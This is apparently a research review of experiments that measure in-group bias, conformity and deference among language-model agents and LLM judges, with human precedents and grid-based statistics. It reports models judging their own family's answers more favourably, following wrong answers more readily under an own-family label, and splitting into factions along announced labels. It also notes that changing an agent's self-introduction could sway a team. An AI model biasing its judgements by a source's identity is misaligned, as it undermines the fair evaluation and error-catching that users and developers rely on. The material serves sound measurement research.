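# Experiments that measure in-group bias and social influence among language-model agents

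## What the experiments measure and the human studies they copy

A language-model agent is a language model that makes choices and exchanges messages with others. Many agents now work in teams, and their teammates may run on the same model or on another developer's. Researchers have borrowed experiments from social psychology, most of them decades old, to test whether an agent treats other agents differently depending on who they are.

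*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a simple experiment of this kind. An agent gets a question with one correct answer, along with replies from seven other participants, who all give the same wrong answer. The prompt presents the seven as models from the agent's own family (one developer's line of models, such as Claude, Gemini or Qwen) in one condition and as GPT models in another. The question and the wrong answer stay the same, so the label is the likely cause of any difference in how often the agent adopts the wrong answer. On average, across the 12 models in the study, agents adopted it more often under the own-family label.

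This matters most for systems that mix models from several developers. A second developer's model may catch mistakes the first one misses, but that benefit shrinks if agents discount a correction because it comes from another model family, or accept an error because it comes from their own. Such bias would also be a security risk, because anyone who can change how an agent introduces itself could change the team's answer without offering a better argument.

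### Three effects

The experiments test for three effects. Here, the actor is the agent whose behaviour the experimenter measures, and the partner is the agent the actor responds to.

*In-group bias* means treating a partner better because the partner belongs to the actor's group. Depending on the task, this could mean helping the partner more, giving it a larger share of points, or adopting its answer more readily. When the group is the model family, real or announced, the bias is called kinship bias.

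A gap between how an actor treats in-group and out-group partners can come from favouring insiders, penalising outsiders, or both. A neutral baseline, which repeats the task with no group information, can separate the two. Suppose an actor adopts a wrong answer in 20 out of 100 trials when its own family gives it, and in 10 out of 100 when another family does. If the actor adopts it in 10 baseline trials, the whole gap is favour towards insiders, whereas if it adopts it in 20, the whole gap is a penalty on outsiders.

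*Exclusion of strangers* is worse treatment of a partner because the actor has no shared history with it. An agent would show this by cooperating with partners it has met before and withholding help from an equally useful newcomer. A stranger can share the actor's group label, so a newly added Claude agent is both an insider and a stranger to the Claude agents already on a team. If every familiar partner in an experiment is from the actor's own model family and every unfamiliar one is from another family, the experiment cannot separate the effect of group membership from the effect of familiarity.

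*Deference* is giving a peer's answer extra weight because of who the peer is said or known to be, such as an expert or an agent that has been right on the last ten questions. It differs from conformity, which is giving up one's own answer for the one other agents give, whoever they are. Experimenters measure deference by presenting the same answer with two different descriptions of its source and comparing how often the actor adopts it. The own-family case above uses the same design, but one description places the source in the actor's own group, so the difference in adoption counts as in-group bias.

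All three names describe behaviour. An agent can behave in any of these ways without having anything like loyalty or suspicion, and the experiments do not test for such states.

### The human experiments

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) introduced the idea of a group with no meaningful basis, to test whether people favour their own group when neither self-interest nor old hostility gives them a reason to. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, 14- and 15-year-old boys guessed the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and the experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to. In the version with paintings, according to the teaching site InThinking, the experimenters had in fact sorted the 48 boys at random. Each boy then awarded points, which stood for real rewards, to two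 other boys, one from each group. The boys favoured their own group even though they received none of the points they awarded.

Experiments on agents copy this design almost exactly. In one condition used by Soffer and colleagues, the prompt assigns the agent to "Group Blue" and mentions that a Group Green exists, without further explanation.

In Tajfel's design, a boy in the Klee group could believe that the other Klee boys shared his taste, so he may have rewarded them for being like him rather than for being in his group. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, cites a 1973 follow-up as evidence that the category itself, not similarity, drives the favouritism. The same ambiguity arises with model families, because two models from one developer are often alike.

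The second template is the line experiment of Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Each student joined a group of people, usually seven to nine, who posed as fellow participants but were working with the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, which differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds, compared with 0.7% for 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else.

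Participants varied widely around the 36.8% average. Of the 123, 29 never gave a wrong answer and six went along with the majority every time. The average also differs between studies. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments of this type and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) gives an average of 25% for the 44 strict replications in that pool. Whether a model conforms "less than humans" therefore depends a good deal on which human results it is compared with.

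Asch always drew the majority from the same student population as the person under test. He noted in a footnote that a general measure of independence would require deliberately varying the relation between the two. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) did so, and the agent experiments follow their study more closely than any other human study. According to InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, the participants were undergraduates on an introductory psychology course. Three confederates, who were helpers posing as participants, introduced themselves as either psychology students (the in-group) or students of ancient history (the out-group). They gave a unanimous wrong answer in nine of 18 rounds. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers down where the confederates could not see them. The table shows how many of the nine wrong answers the average participant followed.

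| Majority | Participant answers aloud | Participant answers in private |
|---|---|---|
| In-group (psychology) | 5.23 of 9 (58%) | 3.00 of 9 (33%) |
| Out-group (ancient history) | 0.75 of 9 (8%) | 2.33 of 9 (26%) |

Over all four cells, participants followed the majority in 138 of 432 cases, or 32%. Soffer and colleagues mistakenly quote that 32% as the human rate without group labels, and read the study as a rise from there to 58% and a fall to 8%. Every participant faced a majority with a group label, so the study has no neutral baseline, and 32% is the average of the four conditions. The gap between 58% and 8% is real and very large, but we can't tell from the study how much of it comes from favouring the in-group and how much from penalising the out-group.

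The gap in the left-hand column shrinks to seven percentage points when participants answer in private (right-hand column), and that difference is not statistically significant. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes compliance, which is going along in public while keeping one's own view, from acceptance, which is adopting the group's view and still holding it in private. This distinction suggests that much of the 58% was compliance, though probably not all of it, since Abrams and colleagues also report that in-group confederates left participants more uncertain than out-group ones did.

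Soffer and colleagues' experiment varies who the peers are but not who will see the agent's reply, so it is hard to say whether an agent's rate should be compared with the human rate of 58% in public or 33% in private. Comparisons that use only the public figures may overstate the relevant human effect.

Spears offers a more charitable account of in-group conformity, arguing that relying on one's own group can be rational when its members are likely to have relevant knowledge. This is why the experiments use questions with a known correct answer and make the majority wrong. Experimenters can then count the errors an agent adopts, but these errors do not show that trusting the source was unreasonable given the information the agent had.

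### Confounds, controls and random assignment

Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović (2019), in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, point to a confound in the 1990 study, meaning a second difference between the groups that could also explain the result. Psychology students may have looked more competent at a psychology experiment than ancient historians did, so participants may have followed them mainly for their supposed skill rather than their group membership.

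A control is a comparison that rules out such an alternative explanation, usually by changing only the factor in question. Ušto and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity, which has no bearing on eyesight. Students in Sarajevo did the line task with five confederates, whom the experimenter presented as Bosniaks (the participants' own ethnic group), as Serbs, or without mentioning ethnicity. Participants followed the wrong majority in 52% of critical rounds with the in-group, 16% with the out-group and 35% with no group named. People attribute this pattern to the 1990 study, which, unlike this experiment, had no condition without groups.

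However, the study assigned only some of its students to conditions at random. Random assignment evens out differences between people on average, so that they are less likely to explain a difference in results. Ušto and colleagues randomly assigned the Bosniak students to the in-group or out-group condition, but put all the students who had declared themselves Serbs or Croats in the no-group condition. That condition held nine Croats, seven Bosniaks, one Serb and four others. Randomisation therefore supports comparing the in-group's 52% with the out-group's 16%, but not comparing either with the no-group condition's 35%. Ušto and colleagues also grant that a Serb label in Sarajevo may remind students of the war of 1992–1995. The 16% would then partly measure hostility towards one particular group, which Tajfel's empty labels were meant to exclude.

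The human effect can be tiny with a milder label and a different task. In *Peer influence*, a study from 2013, 24 people estimated numbers of dots after seeing someone else's estimate. Their answers matched an in-group member's in 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's in 65.4%.

An advantage of testing agents is that an experimenter can put the same question to the same model under every label, each time in a fresh conversation. A person who has done the line task once knows the trick, so a human study needs different people for each condition. With a model, the experimenter can compare answers to the same question across labels, which largely removes differences between participants.

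The wording of a label can still introduce a confound. A model might respond differently to "blue" and "green" for reasons unrelated to groups, so Soffer and colleagues swapped the colours and got the same results to within 1%. Their design doesn't allow a similar swap for family names, because it uses GPT as the out-group for every model. The name GPT has a reputation, as "psychology student" did in 1990, so a lower rate of following GPT peers could reflect distance from outsiders in general or some association with GPT in particular. Teams of real models from different families are even harder to interpret, because the partner's wording and accuracy change along with its name.

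### What a model writes about groups and what an agent does

Other experiments test how language models write about "us" and "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A second program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could continue a sentence from those two words alone, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". If one in three "They are" sentences were positive, for example, about one in two "We are" sentences would be. In human-written sentences from the web text that developers use to train models, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%.

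Training text seems to be the main source of the bias. When Hu and colleagues trained several older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, the two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. They then trained GPT-2, a small early model, on the same posts without those that praised the in-group or disparaged the out-group, and its bias was about as low as in the original GPT-2, or lower. Models that developers had also tuned on human preferences tended to show less bias, and agents generally run on models of that kind.

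The sentence-completion test does not involve a partner. The "we" in its sentences has no fixed membership and often does not refer to a meaningful social group. In one published example, a customer-service department apologises for an inconvenience in a "We are" sentence, which the classifier counted as negative talk about the in-group. A model could strongly favour positive "we" sentences on this test and still divide points evenly between a Claude agent and a Qwen agent. The reverse is just as possible. Sentence completion is evidence that a model has associations that could produce group bias, but it does not show whether an agent acts on them.

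Observing agents interact is not enough to show whether they favour their own group either. He, Wallis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied a simulated social network of 33,299 chatbots and found that communities formed around bots that used the same language. Among the bots that mostly used English, communities formed around similar posts. This comes closer to measuring in-group bias than sentence completion does, because it records how bots behave towards others. But bots with a common language may also have more to reply to in each other's posts, and the same clusters would appear if the bots responded only to content and ignored group membership. To separate these explanations, an experimenter must assign the group labels and hold the messages fixed.

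## The grid of pairings and the calculation that isolates kinship

When the partners are real models, their wording and accuracy vary along with their family. These experiments therefore use a grid of pairings, a table in which every family appears as both an actor (in a row) and a partner (in a column). Because every actor meets the same partners, the experimenter can estimate the differences between partners and subtract them.

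The calculation is easiest to follow when one model grades others. Developers often rank systems by having a language model act as a judge, which reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family. The judge is the actor in this grid, and the partner is the family that wrote the answer.

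### Building the grid

Awuni and colleagues used four model families that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI. No judge scored its own answers. Many studies of judges measure self-preference, a model's favour for its own text, but a model could favour its own text without favouring text from the rest of its family.

The researchers began with 200 questions and dropped six because at least one family's answer failed a check on length and quality. Each remaining question had four answers, one per family, which makes six pairs. Each of the four judge families compared every pair twice, so that each answer came first once. That gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements.

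This design is fully crossed, meaning it includes every combination of judge, pair and order equally often. Each family appears in three of the six pairs, so each of the 16 cells holds 3 × 194 = 582 comparisons after merging the two orders into one score. If the cells were unequal, a judge's average would depend partly on which families it judged most often.

The winning answer gets 1 point and the losing answer gets 0, or each gets 0.5 for a tie. The researchers then average the scores from the two orders. Each cell holds the average score that one judge family gave to one family's answers. The two scores in every comparison add up to 1, so the four cells in a judge's row always average 0.5, whatever the judge prefers.

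The researchers excluded a fifth family, Falcon, under rules they had set before computing any bias score. As a judge, Falcon called 88.5% of comparisons a tie, and its own answers had an average score of only 0.063.

### Main effects and interaction

Awuni and colleagues split each cell into four parts:

P(j, c) = m + a(j) + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here P(j, c) is the average score that judge family j gives to answers from family c, and m is the average of the whole grid. The actor main effect, a(j), is how far judge j's average score across all four families lies above or below m. The partner main effect, b(c), is how far family c's average score across all four judges lies above or below m. The interaction, g(j, c), is what remains of P(j, c) after subtracting m, a(j) and b(c). To make the split unique, the a's must sum to zero, as must the b's, and the g's must sum to zero in every row and column.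 In this design every row averages 0.5, so m is 0.5 and every a(j) is zero.

A judge might score its own family's answers highly because it scores all answers highly, because all judges score that family highly, or because of an interaction between that judge and that family. Only the interaction can be kinship bias. The cells where judge and answer come from the same family f lie on the diagonal of the grid, so the quantity to estimate is the interaction term g(f, f).

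A positive value there shows that judges from the same family as an answer's author score it higher than other judges do, but not that the shared family is the reason. It also doesn't show whether judges favour their own family or penalise the others. The interactions in a row sum to zero, so a Qwen judge that marks up Qwen answers produces the same numbers as one that marks down everyone else's. A grid of pairwise choices has no neutral baseline to distinguish them.

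### Why rows mislead and columns do not

The obvious test compares a judge's score for its own family with its scores for the other three. This is the row contrast, and it gives wrong answers for individual families. The own-family cell contains b(f) + g(f, f). The other three partner effects must sum to −b(f), so they average −b(f)/3, and the other three interactions in the row average −g(f, f)/3 for the same reason. Subtracting gives

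row contrast = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

The term b(f) reflects how highly all the judges rate family f's answers. A family that writes good answers will therefore look biased as a judge even if its judging is fair.

The column contrast keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. It compares the score that family f's answers get from their own family's judge with the average score that the same answers get from the other three judges. Every cell in the column contains the same b(f), so subtraction removes it:

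column contrast = 4/3 × g(f, f)

The table applies both contrasts to the results of Awuni and colleagues. (Llama's last two cells differ from a subtraction of the printed scores by at most 0.001, because of rounding.)

| Family | Own-family cell | Rest of row | Rest of column | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
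| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen and Yi judges favour their own answers equally, but the row contrast makes Qwen look strongly biased (0.160) and Yi look fair (−0.004). Qwen's column averages (0.620 + 3 × 0.544) / 4 = 0.563, which is 0.063 above the grid mean, so its b is 0.063 and its interaction is 0.620 − 0.563 = 0.057. Yi's column averages 0.440, so its b is −0.060 and its interaction is 0.497 − 0.440 = 0.057. The row contrast differs between the families because it adds 4/3 of 0.063 to Qwen's result and subtracts 4/3 of 0.060 from Yi's.

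The researchers computed a strength score for each family from its wins and losses. Across the four families, this score correlates with the row contrast at r = 0.95 and with the column contrast at r = −0.24. Four families are too few to estimate any correlation precisely, but the algebra predicts a high one for the row contrast.

This problem does not affect the average over all families, because the b's sum to zero. Both contrasts average 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points of extra support (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). A study with a balanced grid can therefore use either contrast to show that judges favour their own families on average, but it must use the column contrast to identify which judges do so most.

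Chen, Wang and colleagues had already argued in *Beyond the Surface* that the difference between a judge's scores for itself and its scores for others reflects quality as well as bias. They use reference judgements as a proxy for each answer's true quality. The column contrast doesn't need these because it uses the other judges' scores for comparison.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in research on self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favorably. People who rate themselves above their friends may overestimate themselves, or may really be more capable. Kenny recommends subtracting from a person's self-rating both how that person rates others in general and how others rate that person. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* (2008) shows that the choice of comparison can change a conclusion. Self-enhancement was associated with good psychological adjustment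 when the researchers compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of others, but the association disappeared once they controlled for how others saw them.

### Controls for quality

Awuni and colleagues also used a logistic regression, which predicts the scores from several factors at once, to test whether quality explains their result. The coefficient for sharing a family was 0.270 with no other factors included, which multiplies the odds of winning by 1.31. It rose to 0.301 when all the other factors were added, including each family's ability and the length of the answers. For 248 pairs that two researchers had judged without knowing the source, adding the human verdict raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

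These checks are weaker than they look. All four judges score every answer, so an answer's quality is unrelated to whether the judge shares its family, and controlling for quality could hardly have lowered the coefficient. A control can lower it only if it varies between judges of the same answer. The similarity in style between judge and candidate does vary in this way, but it did not predict the scores.

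The average effect is fairly robust. It was positive in all 72 alternative analyses, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0002. A rerun with the smaller judge models gave an average of 0.066. The figures for single families are less stable. Qwen and Yi had equal lifts in the main run, but in the rerun Qwen's was 0.037 and Yi's was 0.083. Removing Qwen from the judges lowers the main run's average to 0.037.

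### Text familiarity

Judges may prefer predictable text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. Text from a close relative tends to get higher probabilities because related models learn similar writing habits. A judge that rewards predictable text would favour its family even without any information about who wrote the answer.

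Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found each answer, using the first 400 characters. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, or typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. When they added the difference in predictability between the two competing answers to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family then multiplied the odds of winning by 1.12 instead of 1.35, an effect that was still significant (p = 0.006).

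This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Shared training data could make a text both easier for the judge to predict and closer to what it prefers, and predictability may also correlate with qualities that a judge has good reason to reward. Adding a factor to this kind of regression can change the coefficients even without a causal link. The remaining 0.116 is also an imperfect measure of kinship, because 400 characters capture familiarity only roughly. Awuni and colleagues propose a more direct test that varies an answer's predictability while holding its quality fixed.

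Other experiments have tried to remove the cues. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words in each answer with synonyms, and judges then favoured their own answers less. When they neutralised differences in style more completely, the preference came back. Surface wording seems to matter, but it can't be the only cue.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a stricter design. Judges scored selections made by models, in a format that hid each model's writing style. Each model still had its own pattern of choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But self-preference was no longer significant after controls for the quality of the selections (the partner main effect) and the severity of the judges (the actor main effect). This is evidence against the idea that any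 kind of familiarity produces favour, though familiar wording may still do so, since the design removed it. In a further experiment, explicit labels for self and other changed the scores.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a different explanation for apparent self-preference. A judge that can't solve a question may endorse a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and its own answers are wrong on those same questions. The paper estimates that correcting for this could cut measurement error by 89.6%. Judges could favor wrong answers from their own family for the same reason, if models in that family fail on the same questions. The column contrast wouldn't remove this effect, because judges from different families fail on different questions.

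### Averaging over both orders

A judge may also pick an answer because it comes first. In the grid of Awuni and colleagues, judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the result for 55.4% of pairs. That share was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Random error alone can't explain reversal rates above 50%. If a judge has a stable preference and picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently each time, it reverses when it picks that answer in one order but not in the other. This has probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, it reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a q of about 0.88 gives Gemma's 78.8%. Llama and Qwen stay under 50%, so their reversals could come from random error, a milder position bias or both.

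Averaging over both orders stops position from helping either family. A judge that always picks the first answer gives each answer 1 point in one order and 0 in the other, so both end up with 0.5.

Scoring each pair in both orders can hide a weak preference. Suppose a Gemma judge slightly favours Gemma answers but has a stronger bias towards whichever answer comes first. It picks the first answer both times, and the pair scores 0.5, the same as if the judge had no family preference. The main estimate may therefore understate family preference, especially for judges as sensitive to order as Gemma.

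Among pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the average effect was 0.211, about three times the main estimate. This isn't a corrected estimate, because it includes only cases where content outweighed position, and many more of those come from Qwen than from Gemma.

Newer judges are more consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 pairs of answers in both orders. The models gave the same verdict in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of the pairs, compared with 44.6% in the study by Awuni and colleagues.

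### Results with other judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a column contrast to medical answers that eight judges ranked from best to worst. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families placed the same answers. This is a large shift, but it includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Judges favored their own answers by about as much, 1.22 positions, so the family result may be partly or entirely self-preference.

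Han and Kim found a less uniform pattern. They took their answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous systems, so each pair of answers already had a human vote. They measured how much more often each judge favoured a developer's systems than the human voters did. The table gives the results for the three developers that also supplied judges.

| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
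|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 |

Han and Kim calculated a row contrast for each judge, which is its figure for its own developer minus its average for the others. The contrast was +0.173 for Opus, +0.129 for Sonnet, +0.193 for Flash-Lite and −0.136 for Haiku, while Luna's −0.039 was not clearly different from zero. Subtracting the human vote controls for quality as the voters saw it, but not for tastes that the judges share. All five judges scored systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, which raises all five contrasts.

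The columns show a different pattern. Google's judge gave Google's systems 0.11 more than the other four judges did on average, while OpenAI's judge gave OpenAI's systems 0.13 less. The three Claude judges gave Anthropic's systems an average of 0.04 less than the two outsiders did. This last result depends heavily on Luna, which favoured Anthropic's systems more than any Claude judge did and agreed poorly with human voters overall. Without Luna, the difference becomes +0.13. With so few judges per developer, the columns can't establish a general rule, but they do show that the diagonal isn't always positive. Haiku also differs sharply from Opus and Sonnet, so one model may not represent its family.

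### Tasks in which an actor can be generous to everyone

The column contrast is enough on its own only when every row has the same average. In most tasks other than pairwise judging, the row averages differ. Suppose that, regardless of partner, family A helps 60% of the time, family B 40% and family C 20%. A's own-family cell is 60% and the rest of its column averages 30%, so the column contrast is 30 points even though A has no kinship bias.

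The calculation must then remove both main effects:

g(f, f) = own-family cell − row average − column average + grid average

For family A this gives 60 − 60 − 40 + 40 = 0. Partner effects matter in such tasks too. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) used a grid of pairings to study how models treat one another. Gemini received the best treatment overall and Grok the worst, so some of the favour Gemini shows to Gemini may be favour that every model shows to it.

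Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, handled both effects in a 12-by-12 grid of models that wrote and scored captions for 4,500 images. They rescaled each judge's scores to a common mean and spread, which removes differences in generosity, and then did the same for the scores each caption writer received. After both steps, all 12 models had a positive value for their own captions.

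Rescaling makes the size of these values hard to interpret. The highest was 3.02, for the model InternVL2.5-8B, and the maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3. So the score this model gave its own captions was far from the 11 other scores they received, but the gap could still be small in the original points if those 11 were close together.

### Agents that act on each other

Unlike an answer and its judge, two agents that trade or help each other can respond to one another, so each is both actor and partner. Psychologists analyse data from such pairs with the social relations model, which Kenny (2021) says he developed with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites this model as background for a study of debating agents.

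The social relations model splits behaviour into the same parts as the judging grid, but calls the interaction a relationship effect. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, illustrates it with a team in which A trusts B. This may be because everyone in the team is trusting, A trusts everybody, everybody trusts B, or A trusts B in particular. With only one observation of each pair, the experimenter can't separate A's particular trust in B from chance, and so must measure each pair more than once, which is easy with agents.

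Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people, in which F gives E a score of 9. The average of the grid is 4.1, F's actor effect is 1.88 and E's partner effect is 0.08. These add up to 6.06, so the relationship effect is 2.94, the amount by which F's score for E exceeds what their general tendencies predict. E gives F a 3, which is 0.89 below the predicted score, so E does not reciprocate F's unusually high score.

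The model adds two correlations that one-way judging lacks. Generalised reciprocity is the correlation between an agent's actor effect and its partner effect, and it is positive if agents that help more also receive more help. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects within a pair, and it is positive if B gives A special help when A gives B special help. The two can differ. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, analysed whom the employees of a technology firm asked for advice. They estimated dyadic reciprocity at 0.73 and generalised reciprocity at 0.34, though the second estimate was much less certain.

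Reciprocity can look like kinship bias. If two copies of a model both start a repeated game by cooperating and then reciprocate, their cell in the grid will show high cooperation even if neither responds to the other's model family. Measuring cooperation in the first round avoids this problem because neither agent has yet seen the other act.

Unlike a person, a model can be paired with a copy of itself, so the diagonal of the grid can be filled. In Kenny's example the diagonal is empty, and the usual formulas for human groups work around the gap. But if each family has only one model, researchers can't use the diagonal to separate favour for an identical copy from favour for the family. They could instead enter several models per family as separate actors and treat "same family" as a property of the pair, much as Koster and colleagues did with "same boss".

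The social relations model also treats its actors as a random sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. Four or five well-known language-model families are not a random sample, so effects estimated from a small grid apply only to the families in it.

### What incomplete grids cannot identify

*A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) sets out what a design needs to estimate all parts of the social relations model. Actors must meet several partners, partners must meet several actors, and individuals must appear in both roles. A round robin, in which everyone meets everyone else, satisfies these requirements, as does a block design, in which two subgroups meet only each other. But if each subgroup is a model family, a block design never pairs two agents of the same family, so it provides no data on kinship.

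Self-play has the opposite gap, because it leaves out pairings between different models. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 repeated games with five models, each playing only against itself. The design is perfectly balanced across payoffs, languages and assigned personas, which suits a study of whether larger payoffs change behaviour. For measuring kinship, however, it fills only the diagonal of the grid, where each cell is the sum m + a(f) + b(f) + g(f, f). A model that cooperates with everyone and a model that cooperates only with its own kind could have the same values there.

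A single fixed out-group, such as GPT in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, leaves a subtler gap. In the grid's terms, the difference between a model's response to its own family's name and its response to the name GPT is

[b(f) − b(GPT)] + [g(f, f) − g(f, GPT)]

The first bracket is the difference in reputation between the two names, and the second is the effect specific to the match. Testing more models against GPT would make the total more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each bracket.

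The smallest grid that can isolate kinship has two model families, each in both roles. Adding the two own-family cells and subtracting the two mixed cells cancels every main effect, including reputation. But this gives one number for both families together, so it can't show whether Claude agents favour Claude, GPT agents favour GPT, or both. Estimating a separate own-family interaction for each family requires at least three families.

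## Separating the family label from the model behind it

The grid of pairings can show that agents treat their own model family differently, but not what they are responding to. A Qwen agent that sides with another Qwen agent may be responding to the name "Qwen" in its prompt or to the other agent's writing style. In an ordinary mixed team, both cues indicate the same family. The difference matters because a developer can easily delete a name from a prompt, but an agent's style is present in every message it sends.

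### Four label conditions

To separate the two cues, an experimenter keeps the models fixed and changes what each agent reads about itself and its peers.

- *No label:* agents see only identifiers such as "agent_3".
- *True label:* each agent sees its own family and the families of its peers.
- *Shuffled label:* every agent carries another family's name. A Qwen model might read that it is a Gemma agent, and that a GPT model on its team is one too. This is also called the mislabelled condition.
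- *Neutral token:* a colour or another empty word replaces each family name.

Three explanations of family bias make different predictions about how a team will split.

| Explanation | No label | True label | Shuffled label | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recognise their family's style | By true family | By true family | By true family | By true family |
| Agents respond to what they associate with family names | No split | By family | By announced name | No split |
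| Agents side with whoever shares their label | No split | By family | By announced name | By colour |

The true-label condition is the most natural experiment to run, but it is the least informative because all three explanations predict the same result. If each family gets its own colour, a split by colour is also a split by family, so the experimenter has to shuffle the colours too. More than one explanation can be true, in which case a team's behaviour would depend partly on its labels and partly on its true families.

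The colour condition is needed because names can sway agents even when no group is involved. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. When the researchers swapped the source names on otherwise identical items, every model in every domain chose an item more often when it carried the name of a source the model preferred. This is an effect of reputation, since a model that favours Booking.com does not belong to Booking.com's group.

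### Two games for mixed teams

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested all four conditions in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) and ran 50 games per configuration. Some teams had families of equal size, while others had one larger family, such as a 4/3/2 split in a team of nine.

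In each round, every agent casts a vote and sends it, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. Agents read only the messages addressed to them.

In *Leader Election*, the team must choose a representative. It succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In *Exclusion*, agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires two-thirds of the votes. The team succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest original family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for teams of 25. In both games the team wins or loses together, and the instructions do not reward an agent for supporting its own family.

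### Measuring a split

The researchers turn each game into an agreement graph, in which an arrow runs from agent i to agent j if i ever wrote to j. The weight of the arrow is

w(i → j) = (times j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) / (times i wrote to j)

Contacts with an agent that left before the next round don't count. If A writes to B in five rounds and B's next vote matches A's in two of them, the weight is 0.4.

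The first score is the average weight between agents with the same label, divided by the average weight between agents with different labels. A ratio of 1 means no preference. For Exclusion with 12 agents in equal families, the ratio was 1.04 without labels and 2.98 with true labels.

For the second score, an algorithm without access to the labels looks for clusters of agents that agree with one another more than with the rest of the team. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then measures how well these clusters match the labels, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In runs without labels, AMI compares the clusters with the true families instead. Del Giudice and colleagues call a team factional only if it passes all four statistical tests, two for each score, after a correction for multiple testing.

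Both scores mix whom agents contact with whose votes they follow. Pairs that never made contact count as zero in the averages, so the ratio rises if agents write to more of their same-label peers. Suppose agents follow half of the votes they receive, whoever sends them, but write at least once to 80% of same-label peers and only 40% of the others. The two averages are 0.40 and 0.20, giving a ratio of 2, although no agent gives its own side's votes extra weight. The clusters depend on the raw number of matching votes, which also rises with contact. Choosing to talk to one's own group is also a kind of in-group bias, but it calls for a different remedy.

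Like the grid of judges' choices, the ratio also can't separate favour from exclusion.

### The split follows the visible label

All 24 experiments with family names, true or shuffled, met the test for factions along the visible label, while none of the 12 experiments without labels did. The table gives the AMI scores for teams of nine with equal families.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
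|---|---|---|---|
| No label | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Announced names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | Colours | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

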